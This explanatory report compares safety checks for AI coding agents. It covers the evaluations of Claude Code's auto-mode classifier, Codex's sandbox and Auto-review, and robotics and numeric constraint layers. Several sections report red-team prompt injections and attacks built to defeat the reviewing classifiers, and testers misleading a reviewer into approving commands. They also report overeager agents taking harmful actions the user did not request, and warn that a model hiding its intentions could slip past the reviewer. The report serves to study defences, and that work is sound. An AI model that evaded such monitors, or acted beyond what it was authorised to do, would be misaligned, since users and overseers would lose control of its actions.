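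Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review every action. Whether it is a good default therefore depends on how carefully people review actions in practice.

### A test with 1,053 paid testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked with Claude Code in a prepared environment and approved or rejected its requests as usual. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its real text. The testers knew that this was a coding study and that they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. If they approved the command, nothing dangerous ran.

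The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often each caught a command that the other allowed, from which the full breakdown follows:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

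The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using them as a second check would have added little. They also blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate did not change. This decline is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% approval rate, because the testers should have refused every one of these commands.

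The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer working on a real product, because neither the code nor the computer was theirs. Developers would probably catch more dangerous commands on their own projects, but even at four times the testers' rate, they would catch only 54%, well below 89%.

The task was also easier for the classifier than much of its real work. A clearly dangerous command inserted into an unrelated session has no connection to what the user asked for, so the classifier hardly has to judge whether the user consented to it. Errors in judging consent caused most of its misses in March, when it caught 83% of real overeager actions. The study also compares only how many dangerous commands the testers and auto mode missed. Anthropic does not report how many harmless requests the testers rejected or auto mode blocked, so the results don't show which interfered more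 with legitimate work.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on both the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

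Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode. The difference was in the same direction at every severity level Anthropic tested.

This comparison comes from real projects, but it can't establish that auto mode caused the difference. Auto mode was optional at the time, and the people who chose it may have worked more carefully or used it for safer tasks. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode than in manual mode, the share with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode prevented nothing. Readers can't check this because Anthropic does not give the number of sessions or the share of all sessions that were flagged.

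### Tests by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs

Anthropic also hired outside companies to look for weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared a set of successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects.

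Apollo tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version caught. Across the new and earlier attacks combined, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The results on the unseen attacks are stronger evidence, because Anthropic had studied the earlier ones while making the changes. Anthropic cautions that 7% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to defeat the classifier.

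Trajectory Labs compared Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex, which has a similar mode called Auto-review. The company prepared 72 prompt-injection scenarios, withheld them from Anthropic and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per model. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the loss of sensitive data. The testers also ran both products with their approval checks switched off.

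| Successful attacks | Checks off | Automatic review on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The test provides very little evidence of how well auto mode's classifier works, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without auto mode. If the average of 0.09% covers Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with 720 attempts each, it represents about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. Anthropic emphasises the last column, where no attacks succeeded against those three models and 42 succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. The Codex row is more informative about automatic review in general, because successful attacks fell from 137 to 42.

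The choice of attacks may also have affected the comparison. Trajectory Labs optimised them against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model outside the comparison, so they were new to every model tested. Attacks developed against GPT-5.6 Sol's predecessors might have given different results. The test used browser tools from Trajectory Labs, so it did not include the protections in either company's browser extension. Anthropic acknowledges that the results could also differ with a newer version of Auto-review, which OpenAI had released by the time Anthropic published them.

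### How far to trust Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic ran or paid for all of these tests, chose which results to publish, and used the August results to support a decision it had already made. It also published some figures that weaken its case, including the 17% miss rate and the 0.09% for Claude without auto mode. Anthropic used outside testers and unseen attacks, which makes it less likely that the classifier did well only because the company had prepared it for the test. But nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis of flagged sessions or examine the 52 overeager actions.

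Independent evidence about auto mode as shipped is harder to find. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), an academic paper on approving the actions of coding agents, included auto mode for comparison but ran its classifier on gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model. The paper therefore tested Anthropic's rules and instructions with a different model, and its results can't confirm or correct Anthropic's error rates.

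Of the August results, the tester study best supports replacing routine prompts with auto mode, because the difference is large and both sides judged the same commands. None of the evidence compares auto mode with a careful expert who reviews a few important actions.

### Who gets auto mode by default

Auto mode began in March 2026 as an optional research preview for customers on the Team plan. In its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic recommended using the mode in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

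Auto mode is now the default on every plan and through every cloud provider, for interactive sessions in a terminal or in the VS Code editor with version 2.1.283 or later. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this for all plans on 12 November 2026. The main exceptions are unattended runs started with `claude -p`, programs built with Anthropic's Agent SDK, and organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. These start in Manual mode, where actions that need approval wait for a person. In an unattended run, those actions happen only if a rule or a program approves them.

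Users who had already chosen a different default keep it, and administrators can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

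## A sandbox with a reviewer at its edge in OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's Codex does the same kind of work as Claude Code but checks commands differently. It runs them in a sandbox that limits which files they can change and blocks the network. Commands that stay within those limits run without review. When a command needs to go beyond them, Codex has to ask the user for approval. Since April 2026, a feature called Auto-review has allowed a second model to answer in the user's place.

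### Two separate settings

One setting controls what Codex's commands can do, and another controls when Codex must ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three common sandbox modes:

| Sandbox mode | What Codex can do without approval |
|---|---|
| `read-only` | Inspect files |
| `workspace-write` | Read files, edit files in the project folder (the workspace) and run routine commands there |
| `danger-full-access` | Anything the user's own account can do, including using the network |

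Newer versions package these limits as permission profiles with similar names, such as `:workspace`, according to OpenAI's *Permissions*.

The second setting is the approval policy. Under `untrusted`, Codex requests approval before running any command outside a small trusted set. Under `on-request`, it requests approval only when it needs to leave the sandbox, and under `never` it doesn't request approval at all.

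Users can combine the two settings freely. With `read-only`, the `never` policy gives an agent that can only read files, which suits unattended jobs. With `danger-full-access`, it removes every check. Codex recommends `workspace-write` with `on-request` for projects under version control, and `read-only` for other folders, where a bad edit is harder to undo.

### How the sandbox works

Codex enforces its sandbox with operating system features, using Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap and seccomp on Linux, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The limits also apply to any program that a command starts, so a test runner launched by Codex has no more access than Codex's own commands.

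These limits apply however the agent writes a command, unlike a rule about `git push`. With the network off, any upload fails because the operating system blocks the connection.

In `workspace-write` mode, commands can write to the workspace and to temporary folders. A few folders inside the workspace stay read-only, including `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings, and `.git`, which holds the project's history and scripts that Git runs automatically. Codex needs approval to save a commit because doing so writes to `.git`.

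Reading is much less restricted. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that compilers and build tools depend on files all over the computer, so letting commands read only the workspace would break many ordinary tasks. But commands may also be able to read sensitive files, such as a configuration file containing an API key. Blocking the network stops a command from uploading the key directly, but anything the command prints still becomes part of the prompt that Codex sends to the model.

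Other sandboxes limit more of what an agent can read. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents tools that run an agent's commands in a separate Linux system containing only the folders the user chooses to share. A proxy adds API keys to permitted web requests, so the commands never have access to the keys. OpenAI chose to run commands in the developer's existing environment because a customised laptop can be hard to reproduce elsewhere, and some tools run only on the original machine.

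Codex's cloud version uses separate containers. It first runs a setup phase with access to the network and to any secrets the user has configured. It then removes the secrets and, by default, turns off network access before the agent starts work.

The local sandbox doesn't cover tools on an MCP server or in a connected app. For these, Codex asks for approval if the tool's description declares side effects, and always asks if the description marks the tool as destructive. Both checks depend on the tool's developer describing it correctly.

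### One command inside the sandbox and one that needs the network

Suppose a developer asks Codex to fix a bug in how an online shop calculates delivery dates. The sandbox mode is `workspace-write` and the approval policy is `on-request`.

The agent edits a source file and runs the project's tests with `npm test`. The tests read the project's files and write a short report to the workspace. The operating system permits all of this, so the command runs immediately and its output goes back to the model. Codex doesn't ask for approval, and no reviewer sees the command.

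The agent then writes the command `npm install date-fns` to add a library for handling dates. This command has to download the library from the internet, which the sandbox doesn't allow, so Codex requests permission to run it outside the sandbox. The `approvals_reviewer` setting determines whether the request goes to the user or to Auto-review. If the request is approved, the command runs and downloads the library. The next command starts inside the sandbox again.

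If the agent had run the command without asking, the download would have failed. It would also fail under the `never` policy, and the agent would have to manage without the library. The sandbox therefore doesn't rely on the agent to recognise or admit that a command is risky.

The decision to approve a command matters more because the command can then run without the sandbox's limits. Installing a package can also run its authors' scripts, so whoever approves the installation is trusting that code as well as the agent.

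Users can approve some commands in advance by writing a rule that lets any command starting with certain text run outside the sandbox. OpenAI recommends narrow rules, such as one for `cargo test`, and warns against a rule for everything that starts with `python`. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had written a rule for `python`. Commands covered by such a broad rule also skip the reviewer, because Codex no longer needs approval to run them.

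### Which requests go to the reviewer

OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that the reviewer handles, all of which would otherwise have interrupted the user:

- commands that ask to run with fewer sandbox restrictions;
- network requests that the sandbox or the rules have blocked;
- edits to files outside the folders where Codex may write;
- calls to MCP or app tools that require approval;
- visits by Codex's browser to a new website.

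OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Turning it on doesn't enable the network, unlock `.git` or add folders that Codex can change. The library installation needs approval either way, and Auto-review changes only who gives it. Codex still asks the user directly before it operates a desktop application.

### What the reviewer sees and how it decides

The reviewer is another Codex agent whose only job is to decide whether a proposed action should run. OpenAI separates the two roles because an agent trained to complete tasks may treat a request for approval as one more obstacle. In April, the reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low level of reasoning. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at spotting risks and working out what the user wanted.

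The reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed record of the session. The record usually includes the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, and relevant tool calls with their results. It leaves out the agent's private chain of thought. The reviewer can look up missing facts with read-only checks, although it rarely does.

The Codex reviewer therefore receives more information than the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode originally did. If the agent tries to delete a temporary server, the reviewer can use earlier results to check whether the agent created that server. But it also receives the kinds of text that Anthropic withheld from its classifier to guard against injections and persuasion. OpenAI's evaluation doesn't compare different sets of inputs, so the two companies' results don't show which choice is better.

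The reviewer follows written instructions, which OpenAI publishes with Codex's source code and which companies can adapt. It considers how much harm the action could do and whether the user authorised it:

| Assessed risk | Result |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | The action can run if the instructions allow it |
| High | The action can run only if the user has given enough authorisation and no rule forbids it |
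| Critical | The reviewer refuses |

The instructions mainly cover sending private data to untrusted places, searching for passwords, weakening security settings and causing damage that is hard to reverse. Downloading a well-known date library for a task about dates would probably count as low risk. The reviewer should block an upload of the shop's customer records to an unknown website, whatever reason the agent gives.

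The system fails closed, so an action doesn't run if Codex can't start the review, can't interpret the answer, or times out waiting for it. After a timeout, Codex tells the agent that the timeout alone doesn't mean the action is unsafe.

### What a refusal returns

When the reviewer refuses an action, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's reasons and tells it not to try to get the same result another way. The agent may continue only with a materially safer alternative; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. For example, if the reviewer refused the date library, the agent could write the calculation with functions the project already has.

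Codex ends the agent's current turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. Any other result resets the count of consecutive refusals. The second limit catches an agent that mixes refused requests with acceptable ones. Claude Code's unattended runs no longer stop at such a limit.

The user can override a refusal by choosing the action from a list of recent ones. This permits one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes to the reviewer, along with notice of the user's approval, and the reviewer can refuse again if its instructions don't let users authorise that kind of action.

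### OpenAI's evaluation

To measure how often Auto-review blocks actions that users would allow, Trębacz and colleagues tested it on requests that users had approved in Codex sessions at OpenAI in March 2026. It approved 99.1% of them. When actions that stayed inside the sandbox are included, 99.93% of all actions went ahead.

They illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions:

| Actions | Number |
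|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted the user for all 720 requests, while Auto-review did so for only 3. That is 240 times fewer interruptions, which is consistent with OpenAI's claim of roughly 200 times fewer. The ratio depends on the work and on how the user configured the sandbox.

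The sandbox made most approvals unnecessary before the reviewer did anything. Without it, all 10,000 actions might have needed a check. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen recalls that before Codex had a sandbox for Windows, users there had to approve nearly every command or give Codex full access.

A high approval rate doesn't show that the reviewer is safe, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The snapshot also doesn't show how many of the seven refused actions were dangerous. Ordinary sessions contain too few dangerous actions to measure safety, so the researchers added artificial cases.

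| Test | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial cases of an overeager agent | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Artificial prompt injections, three types of attack | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| Artificial prompt injections, all types | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| Hard version of MonitoringBench | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The first test covered unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations.

OpenAI features the 99.3% figure and puts the 90.2% figure in a footnote. The higher figure covers attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, while the lower one also includes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer let most of the missed cases through because it rated them not serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. If so, some of the "misses" are disagreements about the correct answer, but OpenAI doesn't say how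 many.

The scoring behind the MonitoringBench result is also lenient. The researchers counted a whole session as caught if the reviewer would have refused any action in it, even if that action was a minor step and the reviewer would have allowed the harmful one.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases in any of these tests, so readers can't calculate the margins of error. The artificial cases may also be easier or harder than real ones. In Trajectory Labs' later test with a newer model, Auto-review reduced successful attacks on Codex by about 69%. That result is a reason not to treat 99.3% as the share of real attacks it would stop.

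The usability results are more convincing because they come from real work, although all of it was at OpenAI. By late April, Auto-review sessions made up most of the company's use of the Codex desktop app, measured in tokens. This suggests staff find Auto-review convenient, but a reviewer that was too lenient could also be popular.

### How OpenAI configures Codex for its staff

OpenAI (2026) describes its internal setup in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*. Administrators allow only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` modes, and staff can't override this to get full access. Auto-review handles requests to leave the sandbox.

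The example configuration also lets Codex write anywhere in a folder called `~/development`. This saves an approval each time a task involves two projects, but an error Codex makes while working on one project can then damage another.

The network rules let Codex reach expected destinations without asking, and the example lists Microsoft's login site and the subdomains of openai.com. They block forbidden destinations, such as pastebin.com, a site where anyone can publish text. Codex needs approval to reach any unfamiliar domain.

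An allowlist of this kind is much narrower than general internet access. It restricts where data goes but doesn't check whether a request to a permitted site contains confidential information. Web searches go through an index that OpenAI maintains, so Codex doesn't fetch live pages. OpenAI advises users to treat these results as untrusted too, because a stored page can still contain an injection.

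Other rules let Codex run common read-only commands outside the sandbox without approval. For example, it can view a proposed code change on GitHub or inspect the logs of a server cluster. OpenAI keeps Codex's login credentials in the operating system's protected storage.

Codex also logs users' prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked network requests. When security software reports something unusual on an employee's computer, another AI agent reads these logs to work out what the user asked for and passes its analysis to the security team. This can help people find a harmful action that the sandbox and the reviewer both allowed, but only after it has happened.

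### Limits on effects and judgments about intent

The sandbox and the reviewer offer different guarantees. If the network is off, a command can't upload the shop's customer records, whether the agent is mistaken, has followed an injected instruction or has a convincing explanation, as long as the user has set the limit correctly and the operating system enforces it. Willison thinks Auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode appear to work well, but notes that both need a model to judge each action correctly, while a sandbox doesn't. He considers this difference especially important for people who use smaller models, which make more mistakes and are easier to trick.

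A limit that applies regardless of the model's intent can prevent accidental damage. 24tv.ua's *Будьте обрежені*, a Ukrainian news report, describes rare cases from July 2026 in which Codex deleted the home folders of users who had given it full access and turned Auto-review off. According to Tibo Sottiaux of OpenAI, the model was trying to set up a temporary folder and deleted the home folder by an honest mistake. In `workspace-write` mode, with the workspace set to a single project, the operating system would have stopped Codex from deleting the rest of the home folder.

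The reviewer can make distinctions that the sandbox can't. The operating system treats downloading the date library and uploading customer records alike, as network use, so it has to block or allow both unless someone has written rules about the destinations. The reviewer can compare each request with what the user asked for. But it can also be wrong, and OpenAI's testers found cases in which they could mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues are working on these cases but don't expect this type of reviewer ever to give firm guarantees.

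The sandbox strictly limits what the agent can do without approval. But Auto-review can approve a command to run outside the sandbox, and the effects of that command then depend on the reviewer's judgment. A user who needs a firm limit can set the approval policy to `never` and accept that some tasks will fail.

Inside the sandbox, Codex has neither kind of check on what an action is for. The sandbox lets the agent delete a week of unsaved work as freely as old test reports, and it permits a repair to the delivery dates even if the repair adds a security hole. OpenAI acknowledges that an agent could also put malicious code into one of the project's installed packages. The reviewer doesn't see these actions because they don't need approval.

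Claude Code's classifier reviews most shell commands within a project, so it might stop the deletion of unsaved work. Codex avoids the delay and wrong refusals from reviewing so many commands, but it depends more on the developer being able to undo mistakes. OpenAI advises developers to commit their work often and to inspect Codex's changes as they would a colleague's.

Auto-review is better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it isn't a defence against a model that hides its intentions, because such a model could write a request that looks harmless or cause damage inside the sandbox.

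## Robots that learn while staying on a constraint manifold

ATACOM (acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold), a method from robotics, converts whatever movement the robot's policy chooses into a safe one, whereas gates and sandboxes either allow an action or stop it. Its manifold is a smooth surface in the mathematical sense, unlike the Auton framework's "constraint manifold" of permitted actions.

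A robot that uses reinforcement learning tries random variations on its movements, and its policy comes to favour those that earn a reward. A bad attempt is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot it can damage the arm or hurt someone. Many safe-learning methods merely penalise dangerous movements, so the robot becomes safe only towards the end of training, if at all. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) aims to make every movement safe from the first attempt.

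### Turning a limit into a surface

Engineers write each safety rule as a function k of the robot's state s, and the state is safe when k(s) ≤ 0. Suppose a robot slides a mallet along a straight track towards a wall. Let s be the mallet's position in centimetres, with the wall at 0, so s = −3 means the mallet is 3 centimetres from the wall. The rule is then s ≤ 0.

ATACOM adds a second number, the slack variable μ, which records how much room is left. It can't be negative, and it must satisfy

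k(s) + μ = 0.

At s = −3, the slack is 3. A mallet a centimetre through the wall, at s = 1, would need a slack of −1, which the method rules out. Therefore, only safe positions have a matching value of μ, and each has exactly one.

The pairs (s, μ) that solve the equation make up the constraint manifold. For the mallet, they form a line, s + μ = 0, which starts at the wall and passes through (−1, 1) and (−2, 2). For an arm with seven joints and 21 rules, the manifold is a seven-dimensional surface in a 28-dimensional space.

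A tangent direction points along the surface. On the mallet's line, it is (1, −1)/√2, where dividing by √2 gives the direction a length of 1. A step of length √2 from (−3, 3) adds (1, −1) and leads to (−2, 2), which still sums to 0. A step of (1, 0) would lead to (−2, 3), which sums to 1 and is off the line, because the mallet has moved but the record of the remaining room has not changed. On a curved surface, the tangent directions differ from point to point, so the program in these experiments recalculates them 50 to 100 times a second.

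### Slowing down near the edge

Following the tangent direction isn't enough to keep the mallet out of the wall. Two more steps from (−2, 2) reach the wall at (0, 0), and a third would reach (1, −1), which satisfies the equation but has negative slack. ATACOM prevents this by limiting how fast the slack can change:

rate of change of μ = α(μ) × u_μ

Here u_μ is a control signal, and α is a function that equals 0 when no room is left and grows as the room increases, so the closer the mallet is to the wall, the more slowly it can use up the remaining room.

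The mallet's speed has to match the rate at which the slack shrinks, so the mallet slows down too. For a single rule of this kind, the formulas of Liu and colleagues give

actual speed = requested speed × α(μ) / √(1 + α(μ)²).

With the simplest choice, α(μ) = μ, a request to move towards the wall at 10 centimetres per second has these results:

| Distance from the wall | Actual speed |
|---|---|
| 10 cm | 9.95 cm/s |
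| 3 cm | 9.49 cm/s |
| 1 cm | 7.07 cm/s |
| 0.1 cm | 1.00 cm/s |
| 0 cm | 0 cm/s |

In theory the mallet gets ever closer to the wall but never reaches it. The policy can output any speed, even a random one, and it is never rejected. On a flat table, where the mallet can move in two dimensions, only its movement toward the wall slows down, and it can still slide freely along the wall.

A steeper α leaves requests almost unchanged until the mallet is very close to the wall. The permitted speed then drops suddenly, so the program has to update its calculations more often. A gentle α can restrict motion too much. In one simulation, the gentlest setting kept a robot from reaching its target in the time allowed.

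A complete controller also has to cope with things the robot did not choose. Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*, write the safe command as a sum of three parts:

a_safe = a_drift(s) + a_err(s) + B(s) a

B(s) turns the requested action a into movement along the surface, with the slowing described above. The term a_drift compensates for changes that don't depend on the requested action, such as an obstacle moving towards the robot. The term a_err is normally zero, but it steers the robot back if a knock pushes the robot past a limit.

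The first version of ATACOM used the square of the slack variable μ, which gave each position one positive and one negative value. The tangent directions at these two values could point opposite ways, so the same request might move the robot forwards or backwards. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced the square with a form that gives each position only one value of μ. They also showed a real robot carrying a cup of water to a person who was looking at a phone. When the person reached for an orange, the robot moved out of the way and kept the cup upright.

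### Air hockey on a real robot

The 2024 experiment used an industrial arm with seven joints to hit an air hockey puck into a goal. The rules kept each joint within its range, kept the mallet at the right height and inside the table's edges, and stopped the elbow and wrist from hitting the table.

The policy first learned in a simulator, where it scored on 87% of attempts. On the real table it scored on 12%, because the puck and the arm did not move exactly as they had in the simulation. The robot then made 3,000 practice attempts on the real table over about 24 hours, while a second robot put the puck back each time.

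| Policy on the real table | Goals | Average puck speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained in simulation only | 12% | 0.97 m/s |
| After 3,000 real attempts | 71% | 0.97 m/s |
| Conventional planning program | 30% | 1.23 m/s |

Each test of the learning robot consisted of 100 shots, so the 71% figure could be off by about 9 points in either direction, but the improvement is far too large to be chance. The planning program hit the puck harder but did not adapt to uneven airflow on the right side of the table. The robot did not improve steadily, and after 500 attempts it was playing worse than at the start. It needed to be able to play badly for hours without damaging anything, and the largest violation of any constraint during the tests was close to zero.

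The constraints applied equally to the policy that scored 12% of the time and the one that scored 71%. They kept the arm from hitting the table but did not make it aim well.

### When the assumptions fail

ATACOM's guarantee depends on the engineers knowing the rules and the robot's dynamics (how it responds to commands). Each rule must be a smooth function so the program can calculate which movements bring the robot closer to breaking it. A safe movement must also exist at every moment.

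Liu and colleagues tested the effect of incorrect dynamics in simulated air hockey by giving the controller a false top speed for the arm. When they overstated the speed, the controller issued commands that the arm was too slow to carry out, and the arm broke rules more often. Understating it generally led to fewer violations but weaker shots. Even with the correct speed, the arm broke a rule in 0.1% of attempts, mainly because the controller updated only 50 times a second and the arm did not follow its commands perfectly. If the errors have a known upper limit, the theory still guarantees a limit on how far the robot can stray past a rule, but it does not guarantee that the robot will break none.

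Moving obstacles are harder to avoid. In another simulation, a robot had to cross an area with ten obstacles that moved in fixed patterns at up to the robot's own top speed. It reached its target without a collision in 90% of attempts when it knew their exact speeds, in 64% when it estimated their speeds from noisy positions, and in 34% when it treated them as stationary. Even when it knew the exact speeds, some collisions happened because several obstacles closed in at once and it couldn't avoid them all. ATACOM accounts only for the present moment, so it doesn't stop a robot from entering a gap that is about to close.

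### Letting the robot retreat at full speed

A tenth of a centimetre from the wall, the formula reduces the mallet's speed to a tenth of what was requested, whether the mallet is moving towards the wall or away from it. This slows learning, because a robot that reaches a limit tends to stay there.

*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, July 2026) corrected this with a version called ATACOM-DC. Before changing a movement, the program checks whether the movement would bring the robot closer to each limit, and it ignores any limit the robot would be moving away from. It does this by replacing α(μ) for that limit with a very large number, which brings the fraction in the speed formula close to 1. A robot asked to approach the wall at 10 centimetres per second still moves at 1 centimetre per second, but if asked to back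 away at 10, it moves at almost the full speed.

The team tested ATACOM-DC in simulations of air hockey and of a quadrotor drone, repeating each experiment with 15 random starting points. The robots learned faster than with the original method and generally performed better by the end of training. Both methods kept violations close to zero, although ATACOM-DC sometimes had slightly more at the start. ATACOM-DC's guarantee still requires a perfect model of the robot and its limits. In air hockey, the faster movements may cause small violations because the model leaves out the motors' turning forces. The researchers haven't yet tried ATACOM-DC on a real robot.

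### Robots that follow written instructions

ATACOM can also constrain a model that takes instructions in ordinary language. Tölle and colleagues used π0, a general-purpose robot model that turns camera images and a written command into movements. They trained it on about 300 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm safely, then told it to pick up an object, such as a strawberry or a tennis ball, and put it in a box.

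Although the model was trained only on safe demonstrations, it often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. With ATACOM between the model and the arm, all the recorded movements were safe, and the model needed no extra training. The average time per completed task rose from 23 to 25 seconds. The average success rate stayed about the same. It rose on the easiest task, where avoiding the table led to a better grip, and fell on the most cluttered one.

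The layer works quickly because it doesn't have to run the large model. The model produced movements for 15 steps a second, and the layer recalculated the safe directions 60 times a second. But the researchers themselves had to draw the boxes around the obstacles to tell the layer what to avoid, and they name the need to know the constraints in advance as the method's main limitation. The layer also had no rule about which object to pick up, so putting a pear in the box instead of a strawberry would not have broken any constraint.

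### Correcting the numbers in a tool call

Most tool calls have no equivalent of a robot slowing down. For example, an agent either deletes a file or leaves it alone. But some calls consist mainly of numbers, such as the amounts in a payment or the shares in an investment portfolio, and software can adjust the numbers instead of refusing the call.

The usual method is projection, which replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

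ã = the permitted action â that minimises dist(a, â),

where a is the proposed action and dist measures the distance between two actions.

Suppose the online shop's agent can issue refunds and vouchers, and the shop limits their combined value to 200 dollars per order. If x is the refund and y is the voucher, the permitted pairs satisfy x ≥ 0, y ≥ 0 and x + y ≤ 200. These pairs form a triangle on a graph. A customer's 180-dollar lamp arrives broken, and the agent proposes a full refund and a 60-dollar voucher as an apology. The point (180, 60) is outside the triangle because the total is 40 dollars over the limit.

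The shortest path back to the line x + y = 200 meets it at a right angle, so projection reduces both amounts equally. It takes 20 dollars off each and returns (160, 40). The distance is √(20² + 20²) ≈ 28.3, compared with 40 if the whole reduction came from the refund or the voucher alone.

The triangle is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two permitted points stays inside it. A closed convex region always has exactly one point nearest to any proposed action. If the shop permitted refunds of up to 50 dollars or of exactly 150, a proposed refund of 100 would be equally close to 50 and 150, and the software would need another rule to choose between them.

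In *BIASMIX-FINANCE*, Kukreja, Abraar and colleagues applied projection to investment portfolios written by language models. They asked three models to divide money among 16 funds, using prompts designed to bias the advice. In 67.2% of the tests, the original portfolio broke at least one limit on risk, fees or diversification. After projection none did, because projection always produces a permitted portfolio if one exists. The median correction was 0.066, equivalent to moving about 4.7% of the money from one fund to another if the portfolio's shares add up to 1. The researchers conclude that the corrections usually preserved the intent of the original portfolio. But the original came from a biased prompt, so staying close to it doesn't make the result good advice.

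### Numerail and its separate check

A graduate student proposed a general version of this idea for AI agents in *Can we “align” AI by governing the numbers it pushes?* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The system, Numerail, is a prototype, and the post contains no test results.

Its main example is a fictional agent that runs an emergency room. Experts set numerical limits, such as a maximum opioid dose of 0.1 milligrams per kilogram per hour and at least two ventilators in reserve. The agent submits its decisions as a list of numbers, and Numerail handles the list as follows:

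1. If the numbers satisfy every limit, Numerail carries them out unchanged.
2. If they break a limit, one component looks for the smallest correction that satisfies them all.
3. A separate component checks the corrected numbers against every limit.
4. If the check fails, or no correction exists, nothing happens.

The separate check is the best part of the design. Finding the nearest point can take complicated software, while checking a point only requires comparing numbers with limits. A bug in the software that finds the point might produce a poor correction, but the correction would still have to pass the check. The checker could also be small enough to test thoroughly, as Anderson required of a reference monitor.

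Some of the post's examples do not fit convex geometry. Ventilators and intravenous drips come in whole numbers, but the nearest point in a convex region may contain a fraction, and rounding it could break another limit. The check would catch the broken limit, but Numerail would then need another way to find a correction.

### When the nearest number is a bad choice

A small change to a number can still defeat the purpose of an action. In the lamp example, the obvious solution is to refund the full 180 dollars and reduce the voucher to 20 dollars. Projection instead leaves the refund 20 dollars short, because it counts a dollar of refund the same as a dollar of voucher.

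The result also depends on the units. If the agent issued the voucher as 600 loyalty points worth 10 cents each, the same calculation would return a refund of 140.40 dollars and 596 points. Nearly all of the reduction would come from the refund because the shop counts vouchers in smaller units. Developers can prevent this by weighting the numbers differently, but then they have to decide in advance which amounts matter most.

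Projection is riskier when a forbidden number is a sign that something has gone wrong. Suppose the emergency room's agent should order a dose of 0.02 but misplaces the decimal point and orders 0.2. Projection would change the order to 0.1, the nearest permitted dose, which is still five times the correct one. If a prompt injection causes the shop's agent to attempt a refund of 10,000 dollars, projection would reduce it to 200 dollars, which the attacker would still receive. If a gate refused these calls instead, the attacker would get nothing and someone would have a chance to notice the wrong dose.

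These results occur because the permitted point nearest to a forbidden one is always on the edge of the region, so a corrected action always reaches at least one limit. That may be reasonable for a robot that needs to move quickly, but a refund limit is meant to be a maximum, not a recommended amount.

Even in robotics, another safe action can work better than the nearest one. Krasowski and colleagues compared projection, which picks the safe action closest to the unsafe one, with action replacement, which can pick any safe action, such as a random one or a command from a backup controller. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms in their tests on a pendulum and a simulated drone. They also note that some choices have no meaningful distance between them. For example, if an agent proposes to email the wrong customer, there is no "nearest" correct customer to email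 instead.

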